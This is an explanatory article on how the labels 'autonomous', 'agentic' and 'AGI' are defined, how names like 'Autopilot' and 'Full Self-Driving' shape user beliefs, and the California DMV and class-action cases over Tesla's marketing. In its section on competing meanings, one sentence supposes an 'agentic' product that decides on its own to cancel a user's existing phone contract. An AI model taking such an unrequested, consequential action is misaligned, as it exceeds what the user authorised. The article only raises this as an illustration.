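# How the labels "autonomous", "agentic" and "AGI" affect liability and regulation

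## What the labels mean and where the law meets them

A capability label is a word or product name used to describe what a system can do. Common examples in AI include "autonomous", "agentic" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). These labels appear in advertisements, owner's manuals, investment contracts and statutes, and no authority has fixed a single meaning for any of them.

A product's label can differ greatly from its user's legal duties. Tesla sells American drivers a software package named Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, promises a car "able to drive itself almost anywhere" under the owner's active supervision, but also says the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The person at the wheel must watch the road for the whole trip and stays responsible for the car, however much of the driving the software does. According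 to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), those owners are still legally in control. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that Tesla now calls the package "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

### Competing meanings

"Autonomous" often just means working without supervision. The European Union's machinery rules come close to this. They define autonomous mobile machinery as machinery whose essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator", as quoted in *autonomous systems*, an explainer from the German digital research institute bidt. bidt points out that, oddly, a machine stops being autonomous under this definition if one of those functions fails, when it would be more natural to say that it has stopped being safe.

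Some people call a vehicle "autonomous" when it has no human on board, although a remote driver may be steering it. In an older sense from robotics, the word means independent of outside help. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually known as J3016, keeps to that sense and calls a vehicle that depends on communication with outside entities for important functions "cooperative rather than autonomous". The most demanding definition is in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary. As bidt quotes it, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight.

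Suppose a taxi with nobody at the wheel relies on a live data link and goes where the passenger tells it. It is autonomous if the word means driving without a supervisor, but not if it means operating without outside communication, and it falls far short of autonomy under ISO/IEC 22989. SAE International stopped using the word because of this ambiguity. It also rejects "self-driving", because people apply that term to a car with no driver present, a car whose user is not driving, and a car in which software does any part of the driving, which would include one using adaptive cruise control.

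"Agentic" is newer and, if anything, looser. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools such as a web browser. In the weaker sense of the word, a human sets the goal and supervises the work. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a literature review in which a person supplies the research question and the system searches for papers, filters them and writes the summary. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word in a stronger sense, describing systems "capable of formulating goals" that act without continuous human supervision.

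A system that takes its goal from the user but picks its own sub-goals falls between the two, and is probably the case that matters most to a customer. Suppose someone asks for a cheaper phone contract. A seller could use "agentic" to describe a product that compares tariffs and reports back, or one that decides cancelling the existing contract would be a useful step and cancels it.

Some researchers doubt that agentic systems form a distinct class. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) treats being agentic as a matter of degree, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and many-sided, depending partly on where people deploy the system. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a finding that no clear legal definition of agentic AI existed at the end of 2025. In law, "agent" has long meant a person with authority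 to act for someone else, but a maker does not give software that authority by calling it an agent.

Definitions of "AGI" differ mainly in whether they focus on cognitive ability or economic usefulness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) focuses on cognitive ability, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with tests adapted from human psychometrics. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The paper expressly covers human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

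OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition depends on "autonomous", which is itself a contested label. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, instead describes AGI in terms of cognition, as systems "generally smarter than humans".

Even a single definition of AGI can be read in several ways. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that "human" could mean the best human at a task, a randomly selected one, or an average over everybody. Surveys of experts often avoid this ambiguity by asking about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

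In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that generality and capability are independent. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. By his standard, AGI arrived years ago.

These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, but the organisation behind the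 benchmark had cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychometric profile, efficiency in learning new skills, or a ladder of capability levels, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for newer models. The disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss. Unless a system passes every proposed test, whether it counts as AGI will depend on which definition governs.

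### Ambiguity, vagueness and falsehood

A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "AGI" does, and vague if it has one meaning with no clear boundary. "Agentic" is vague if it describes a spectrum, because nobody can say where on the spectrum the word begins to apply. OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is both ambiguous and vague, because "humans" has several possible meanings and "highly" has no clear threshold.

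Falsehood is a different problem, in which the words are clear enough but the facts contradict them. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a notice from California's motor vehicle regulator, calls Tesla's product names misleading, but it also quotes an advertisement for a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". People can argue about what "self-driving" means in a name like "Full Self-Driving", but the advertisement leaves very little room for argument because the cars did require action.

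The law has different tools for ambiguity, vagueness and false statements. To settle which meaning of an ambiguous term applies, a legislature can define it, a seller can add a qualifying word, and a court reading a contract can hear evidence of what the parties meant. A definition that replaces one vague word with another leaves the term vague. A vague term needs a cutoff, such as a number or a test score, or a named person or body with the power to decide whether it applies. In criminal law, an American court can strike down a statute so vague that it gives no fair notice of what it forbids. The usual remedies for a false statement are withdrawal, correction, penalties and damages, and better drafting of the term does not help a buyer who has already paid.

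The categories overlap. If a seller knows that most buyers will take an ambiguous name in its stronger sense, but the product only satisfies the weaker one, the seller is in much the same position as one who stated the stronger sense outright.

### Capability, permission and responsibility

One label can also conflate what a system can do, what it is allowed to do, and who is responsible for the result. The Pentagon's definition of a fully autonomous weapon combines the first two. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that a weapon meets this definition if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without human intervention. On that reading, a drone that could pick its own targets but may only attack those an operator has chosen is not fully autonomous, because it lacks the authorization.

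SAE International, by contrast, mostly ignores permission when it classifies vehicles. A car that can drive itself on any road in the United States still belongs in the highest category even if the law stops it at the Canadian border. The standard doesn't assign responsibility either. Its roles describe the technical operation of a vehicle, and SAE International says they are not legal roles. A court may well consider them when it assigns blame, but the standard doesn't require it to follow them.

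The standard sorts driving features into six levels, according to how the human and the system divide the work.

| Level | SAE name | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human (no sustained automation) |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human, with the system either steering or controlling speed | Human | Human, immediately |
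| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System steers and controls speed; human does the rest | Human | Human, immediately |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System, under stated conditions | System | Human, when the system asks or the vehicle plainly fails |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, under stated conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a typical human driver could manage | System | System |

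The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. The human is always the driver up to Level 2, whereas from Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while switched on. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2. SAE International reserves the name "Driver Assistance" for Level 1, but regulators and carmakers, including Tesla, commonly use it for Level 2 as well.

Two features of the scheme matter for law. First, a level describes roles, so it does not change when somebody neglects theirs. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still supposed to take over. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends the system to work, and SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests could verify that choice from outside. A statute that uses the levels without adding its own test therefore relies a good deal on the manufacturer's word.

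### Where a label has legal effect

Three legal ideas decide much of what happens when a buyer complains about a label. They appear here in their American form.

Courts and agencies use the *reasonable consumer test* to decide whether a statement would probably mislead an ordinary buyer who acts reasonably but doesn't know the SAE levels as an engineer would. They look at the overall impression, so a disclaimer can help the seller, but small print that contradicts the headline is not always enough. An ambiguous label can therefore be unlawful even if one of its meanings is accurate.

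*Puffery* is sales talk too vague or exaggerated for the law to treat as a factual claim. "The smartest car on the road" is probably puffery, but "stops at red lights without your help" is a factual claim because someone can check it. The doctrine awkwardly rewards vagueness, since a label that commits the seller to less tends to be safer for the seller.

*Reliance* means acting on a statement because one believed it. Many misrepresentation claims require it, and they can fail if the buyer never saw the advertisement or knew the truth before paying. A regulator enforcing an advertising law generally does not have to prove that any particular customer relied on the advertisement.

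These ideas apply mostly at the moment of purchase, when a label persuades someone to pay, or to pay more. A label can also have legal effect at three later points. The first is during use, when it shapes how closely people watch the system. Tesla promoted its software in July 2026 with a video of a 93-year-old owner. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the injury lawyer Brian White objects that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. The second is after harm, when the label becomes evidence about blame, including what the maker led people to expect and what the person in charge should have known. The third concerns scope, when the word appears in a contract or statute and determines whether a right or duty applies at all, in which case what customers believed may make no difference.

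## What experiments show about names and user expectations

A label can persuade a buyer or make a driver relax only if it changes what that person believes. Most research on whether labels change beliefs concerns Level 2 driver assistance, which carmakers sell under very different names. There is good evidence that names change beliefs but much less that a name alone changes behaviour, partly because drivers almost always encounter the name along with advertising, instructions and the car itself.

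### What people infer from a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey that asked 2,005 drivers about driver-assistance systems by name alone, without mentioning brands or describing the systems. The survey was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The names were Autopilot (Tesla), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW), Super Cruise (Cadillac) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Each person answered questions about two names picked at random, so roughly 800 people judged each name.

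According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* adds that 34% thought it safe to talk on a mobile phone with Autopilot on, and 16% thought it safe to text. Six percent thought it safe to nap, compared with 3% for the other systems. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, and the other four names differed less from one another.

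With samples of this size, a 15-point gap is too large to be chance, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the name. Autopilot was already well known in 2018, so some respondents probably remembered news coverage or what Tesla's executives had said about it. Teoh had no comparison group that heard a plain description instead of a name, so we can't tell from the survey how many drivers would have misjudged any such system. The correct answer also depended on the system, because General Motors built Super Cruise for hands-free use on certain highways. People who thought they could let go of the wheel with it were not necessarily mistaken.

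In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* (Nees, 2018), an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). They rated each term separately for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. Monitoring matters most here because it separates Level 2 from Level 3. For several terms, the ratings did not match the technical definition or what the cars could do. Nees called the findings exploratory.

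The newest large survey, *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), also counted people who didn't know the answer. It questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 for the UK Department for Transport, using an online panel weighted to match the population. Every respondent answered for all five feature names. The table shows how much attention they thought a driver must pay with each feature switched on. The survey counted "full attention" as the correct answer for every feature.

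| Name | Full attention | Some attention | No attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 33% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 36% | 39% | 4% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 35% | 35% | 7% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 34% | 25% | 5% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 27% | 23% | 4% | 47% |

People gave many more wrong answers about Autopilot and the two Full Self-Driving names than about SuperCruise and BlueCruise, but no fewer right ones. They answered "don't know" more often for the other two names. Although these people still didn't understand the systems, "don't know" is probably safer than a wrong answer, since drivers who realize they don't know have a reason to check the manual.

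The survey also provides some evidence on whether adding a qualifying word can correct a misleading name. Moss and colleagues found little difference between Full Self-Driving with and without "(Supervised)", and 44% of answers were wrong for both. But with the extra word, the share who thought the driver need pay no attention fell from 12% to 4%, while more people chose "some attention", which the survey defined as being ready to take over in some situations. That roughly describes a Level 3 car. The word seems to have mostly replaced the most dangerous misreading with a milder one.

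The share of people who thought a driver could let go of the wheel also fell, from 32% to 22%, and the share who thought a driver could use a hand-held phone fell from 18% to 12%. Because the same people judged both names, they may have noticed the added word more than a shopper who sees only one version would.

A comparison between the names "Autopilot" and "Co-pilot" is less reliable. About 35% of respondents thought a driver could go hands-free with Autopilot, against 22% with Co-pilot. But the Autopilot question, as printed in the report, used "is allowed to", while the Co-pilot question used "can". Some of the gap may therefore come from asking about permission in one case and capability in the other.

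Names had less influence on where people placed legal responsibility. With Full Self-Driving on, 45% gave the person in the driver's seat full responsibility and 7% gave that person none. For "a driverless car", a much stronger term, 39% still chose full responsibility and 15% chose none. More respondents gave the driver full responsibility under Full Self-Driving than said the driver must pay full attention, so some people evidently think a driver can be fully responsible for a car without having to watch the road all the time.

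Brand reputation also shows up in this survey, as most respondents who believed that self-driving cars were already on sale in Britain named Tesla as the maker. Of those who held that belief, 56% were wrong about the attention Autopilot needs, compared with 39% of those who rejected it. The name may have created the belief, or the belief may have affected how people understood the name, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. It also can't identify a customer who paid more because of the name, which leaves some room for Tesla's argument that no consumer was shown to be misled.

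### One car under two names

Researchers can use invented names to test the effect of a name separately from a real product's reputation. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven with a Level 2 system before. All of them drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, with its branding covered or removed. The researchers told half the drivers that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other half that it was called "DriveAssist". Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third had a demonstration on the road.

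The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false, but their emphasis was very different. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed one smiling with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice.

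Before driving, all but two of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to keep watching the road. But for each of eight situations that could lead to a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would step in. The group was also more confident in the system in seven of 18 ordinary driving situations, and more willing to eat, use a phone or drive faster than usual with it on.

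This is a problem for a seller who relies on a disclaimer. Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay attention, but the AutonoDrive group still overestimated the car. People can know they must pay attention and still think little will happen if they don't.

Participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands away from the wheel for 88% of the sampled time and their feet away from the pedals for 70%, compared with 77% and 54% for the DriveAssist group. Both differences were statistically significant. They show greater confidence, but not misuse, because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving. Average speed and time spent using the system hardly differed between the groups.

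The measure most closely related to danger was how quickly people took the wheel when the system switched itself off without warning. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the study, lists among the key findings in its fact sheet that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to take five seconds or more. The full report, which is more cautious, gives the figures as 23% against 6%, but the researchers had set their cutoff at four seconds, and at that cutoff the difference between the names was not significant (p = .22). Only 76 responses were usable, so the percentages are based on about ten slow drivers. The researchers also often told people to take the wheel, which cut the longest delays short. The data therefore don't prove that a name slows reactions.

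The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the name, as Singer and Jenness acknowledge, because the pictures, wording and tone of voice changed with it. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), a later journal article, likewise treats branding and description as a single variable. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group was still more overconfident, so branding may mislead even people who recognise that it exaggerates. However, these are group figures, and the participants who thought the name exaggerated may not be the ones who were overconfident.

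The form of the training also mattered. People who had watched a live demonstration kept their feet off the pedals for 79% of the sampled time, compared with 49% for those who had watched the video. That gap is nearly twice the gap between the two brandings. The demonstration group was also the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds, a significant difference. A salesperson's test drive could plausibly affect how people use the system more than its name does.

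### Experience, design and monitoring

In the AAA experiment, participants' confidence in the system mostly grew after they drove the car, even when it was misplaced. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% believed it. The two groups differed on only three of the eight collision scenarios after the drive, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, not because the AutonoDrive group had learned better. After driving, 84% of the DriveAssist group but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group correctly said that the system could not detect vehicles to its sides.

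Earlier work that Singer and Jenness summarise suggests the opposite. Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, overstated or understated descriptions of adaptive cruise control, then had them make three simulator drives over six weeks. Participants' beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least. A follow-up study on real roads may explain the difference. Over ten drives, its 15 participants tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never encountered. Experience seems to correct the beliefs it tests, and half an hour on a quiet highway tests very few of them. If so, drivers will have few chances to learn the limitations of a system that rarely fails.

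Long-term users still hold some of these beliefs. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, which the 2022 version of the study describes as letting it drive without having to watch the road. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, with the system on than when driving unassisted.

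Super Cruise ranked first in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), but if names were the main cause, Autopilot should have, as it did in Teoh's survey. The report gives several possible reasons. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and men the majority of Super Cruise and Autopilot owners but not of ProPILOT owners. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose the system that seems closest to one.

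ProPILOT Assist's low figure could come from the word "Assist" in its name, but the system's design explains it equally well. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that ProPILOT Assist stays on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas Tesla's and General Motors' systems stopped lane-centring support. Regularly sharing the steering reminds drivers that they are driving, whatever the product is called.

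Unlike names and instructions, driver monitoring responds to what drivers do, regardless of what they believe. Super Cruise uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road, and Tesla added a similar check to Autopilot by 2021. Both systems can lock out a driver who ignores repeated warnings. About 40% of their users told IIHS that the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, although some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout. Most people who had received attention reminders found them helpful.

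Those answers show that drivers accept monitoring, but they don't show how far monitoring makes up for a misleading name. Researchers would have to vary the name and the monitoring separately in the same car to measure that. Both groups in the AAA experiment had the same monitoring, so it can't explain why their beliefs differed, though it may have kept their behaviour within similar limits.

### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence"

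Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested labels for software outside cars in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* They isolated the label's effect better than the AAA experiment could, because they changed nothing else. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one of ten terms and rated the thing it referred to. The terms accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar that thing seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 14% in how controllable it seemed. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more humanlike than most of the alternatives and less controllable than "computer program".

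The same participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these ratings. The task mattered far more, with a gap of about 1.8 points on a five-point scale between the best-rated and worst-rated tasks, compared with at most 0.14 points between "artificial intelligence" and any other term. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing every system with a human may have led participants to treat all the terms as simply "not a human", which would make this a weak test of the terms' effects.

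In the second experiment, 622 people read a version of a short story in which either a manager or a system with one of six names assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee. People rated "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence", and they trusted those two and "robot" more. The term did not affect their answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. Ratings also depended on the task. Of the six system names, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating an employee and the worst for assigning work.

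So calling a product AI can make it seem both more capable and less trustworthy, and it is too simple to say that the label inflates confidence. Both experiments excluded people who could not remember which term they had seen, so the effect is probably smaller among customers who barely notice the label. The experiments also measured trust and fairness, not blame after an accident, and did not test the terms "agent" or "assistant". They cannot isolate the effect of "autonomous" either, because every version of the story described the decision as made "autonomously without human intervention", even when a human manager made it.

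Langer and colleagues took these stories from an earlier study by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" when the task was assigning work. They also found no significant difference when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot". But people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence", an "automated system" or an "algorithm", the word Lee had used. The results of a survey offered as evidence of what consumers think of an "AI" product may therefore depend on whether its questions used that word.

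## False advertising claims over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Two California cases over Tesla's marketing have so far had opposite outcomes. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" broke the law. In October 2026, a federal appeals court stopped a group of buyers from suing Tesla together over a statement on its website about the cars' hardware. The court held that the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement, and it did not decide whether the statement was true. The DMV did not have to show that anyone had seen Tesla's marketing.

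### What the DMV charged

The DMV often needs an administrative law judge's approval to discipline a licence holder, according to Transport Topics in *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. The judge hears evidence from both sides in a proceeding short of a full trial, and the department has the burden of proof.

The case against Tesla began with the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which objected to four pieces of text that appeared on Tesla's website between May 2021 and July 2022. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The third was a sentence about trips with "no action required" from the driver. The fourth said that owners could get in and state a destination, or say nothing and let the car consult their calendar, and that the car would then drive them through city streets and freeways, drop them at the entrance and park itself.

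The DMV argued that by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", Tesla told buyers that its cars would operate as autonomous vehicles, which no Tesla with those features could do. It asked for Tesla's licence to be suspended or revoked and, if applicable, for restitution to people who had lost money.

The California DMV said in its December 2025 press release that it filed the accusations in November 2023, but its own staff certified that they had mailed the original version to Tesla on 28 July 2022. The later date may be that of an amended version, which would also explain why the press release lists only three of the four statements.

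Tesla tried to have the case dismissed before any evidence was heard. According to TimesLIVE (2024), Judge Juliet Cox refused in June 2024, ruling that the accusations, if true, would justify action against Tesla. She held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on 20 November.

Cox found both names misleading, but for different reasons. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes her as placing "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". On her view, "Full Self-Driving" had no accurate meaning when applied to a car that needs a human to watch the road. A disclaimer can therefore do less for "Full Self-Driving" than for "Autopilot", because it would contradict the name rather than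 clarify it.

### Tesla's defences

Tesla relied most heavily on its warnings. Its lawyer said at the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars required supervision and were not autonomous, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla has since argued that nobody can buy or use the features without encountering such a warning, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. If that is right, it is a serious defence, because a warning that every buyer sees is part of the overall impression.

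The California DMV had anticipated this argument in 2022. It quoted Tesla's notice that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous" and argued that the notice contradicted the features' names, so it was itself misleading and did not cure the violation. Cox found a violation despite the warnings, so she must have agreed at least that they were not enough. The experiment with a rebranded Cadillac gives that conclusion some support, because drivers overestimated the car even when they knew the rule.

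Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla's lawyers argued separately that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could. Cox's phrase "unambiguously false" rules out that reading. The argument also implies that the cars already had the hardware to drive themselves, since they would need only new software. The buyers' lawsuit concerns whether they did.

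The best argument for the name "Autopilot" comes from aviation. An aircraft's autopilot can hold a heading and an altitude while the pilots monitor it and remain responsible for the flight, and Level 2 driver assistance is similar. A pilot might well find Tesla's name accurate, but the legal test concerns ordinary car buyers, and Teoh's survey suggests that many of them understand the name differently. A finding that the name is misleadingly ambiguous is therefore consistent with its technical meaning in aviation.

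Tesla also objected that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. There is a more reasonable version of this argument than the one Electrek ridicules as a statute of limitations on misleading the public. If a regulator knows about a name for years and keeps licensing the company, the company has some reason to believe the name is lawful and may spend heavily on the brand. This seems to me a better argument for a lighter penalty than for no violation, since an advertisement can mislead a buyer in 2022 whether or not an official read it in 2016. Cox found a violation despite the objection, and the DMV had charged only statements from May 2021 onwards.

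Tesla's last argument, which it has repeated in court, is that the DMV never proved that any consumer was confused. California's test doesn't require that proof; a statement need only be likely to mislead. Evidence about real buyers still helps to show whether it is, and Tesla's own evidence may have hurt its case. According to Electrek, a poll by Tesla's expert found that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject and doesn't give the poll's questions or sample size, but a poll by Tesla's own expert is unlikely to overstate the confusion.

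### The penalty and Tesla's response

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. The department's director, Steve Gordon, told reporters he wanted to give the company "one more chance", according to Insurance Journal.

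The deadline concerned only "Autopilot" because Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla therefore had to stop using the name Cox called ambiguous, but could keep most of the name she called false if it added "(Supervised)". That addition made little overall difference in the British survey.

The California DMV announced on 17 February 2026, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so there would be no suspension. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* reports that Tesla dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January. Tesla also replaced the $8,000 one-time price of Full Self-Driving with a subscription at $99 a month. As Electrek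 points out, a subscription doesn't require Tesla to promise that the car will eventually drive itself. A subscriber pays for what the software can do that month, while many earlier buyers had paid for abilities they expected it to gain.

Tesla's complaint asking the California Superior Court to overturn the finding is dated 13 February, four days before the DMV's announcement. Tesla says in it that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser. The DMV has said it will defend the decision. Tesla's licences are safe, so its main benefit from winning would be to remove a finding that injured people could try to use against it in crash cases. If the court held that the DMV needed proof of actual confusion, regulators would need surveys or witnesses to challenge a name, whereas they can now rely largely on its wording.

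### Why the buyers' case turned on hardware

In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving on a new Model S. In September 2022 he and four other people brought separate lawsuits, which a federal court in San Francisco combined as *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*. The appeal is known as *LoSavio v. Tesla*.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin recounted that the court had dismissed the warranty claims and sent one group of plaintiffs to arbitration. The court had let the claims for fraud, negligence and breach of California's consumer statutes continue, but only to the extent that they rested on the statement that Tesla's cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves or on Elon Musk's prediction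 that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

From October 2016 until August 2024, Tesla stated on its website's Autopilot page that every Tesla then in production had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a safety level well above a human driver's. Musk announced the equipment in 2016 as "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", the highest level in the SAE scheme.

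A claim that a car has the hardware to drive itself is more precise than a product name like "Autopilot", whose meaning is open to argument. The car's cameras and computer either are or aren't good enough, regardless of how Tesla's software later developed. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving for cars with its third-generation hardware.

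Disclaimers also gave Tesla less protection here. Its manuals and contracts described the technology as driver assistance, but Lin held that they referred to what the cars could do at the time. A buyer could accept those warnings and still believe that the car had all the hardware it would eventually need. Tesla's website said that self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval", which Lin also found consistent with the hardware statement.

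That notice may have helped the plaintiffs. They presented evidence that Tesla had never applied for approval to deploy a Level 3 or higher vehicle in California. If so, the notice could have led customers to blame regulators for a delay that had technical causes, which might excuse them for suing years after they paid. Lin did not decide whether the notice had that effect, but she thought the court could decide this for all the buyers at once.

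The plaintiffs had less success with a claim about a Tesla video whose narrator said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The court dismissed the claim because the car in the video was driving itself, though it drove badly, and the video did not say when customers' cars would do the same.

Relying on the hardware statement had a serious disadvantage, because a buyer could have missed a sentence on a web page. Anyone who paid for Full Self-Driving presumably saw the package's name.

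### Why Judge Lin certified the classes

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many. To win damages this way in an American federal court, the plaintiff must show that the questions common to the class outweigh those that differ from person to person. This is difficult when the claim depends on reliance, because each buyer may have had different reasons for paying. Under California law, however, a court can infer that the whole class relied on a misrepresentation, without asking each member, if the seller made the same important misrepresentation to all of them. The statement must actually have reached them.

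Plaintiffs often show that the whole class was exposed to a claim by pointing to a product label, which every purchaser encounters. They can also point to an advertising campaign so large that it leaves "little doubt that almost every class member" saw the message. Tesla had no such label and did no traditional advertising.

Judge Lin counted Tesla's lack of advertising against the company. Tesla sold its cars directly, without independent dealers, so customers learned about them on its website. The Autopilot page was typically the only detailed written description of the software. Lin accepted that nobody had to open that page to buy a car, but she thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars would have read it. She compared the page to a product label, since courts assume exposure to a label even though some shoppers never read it.

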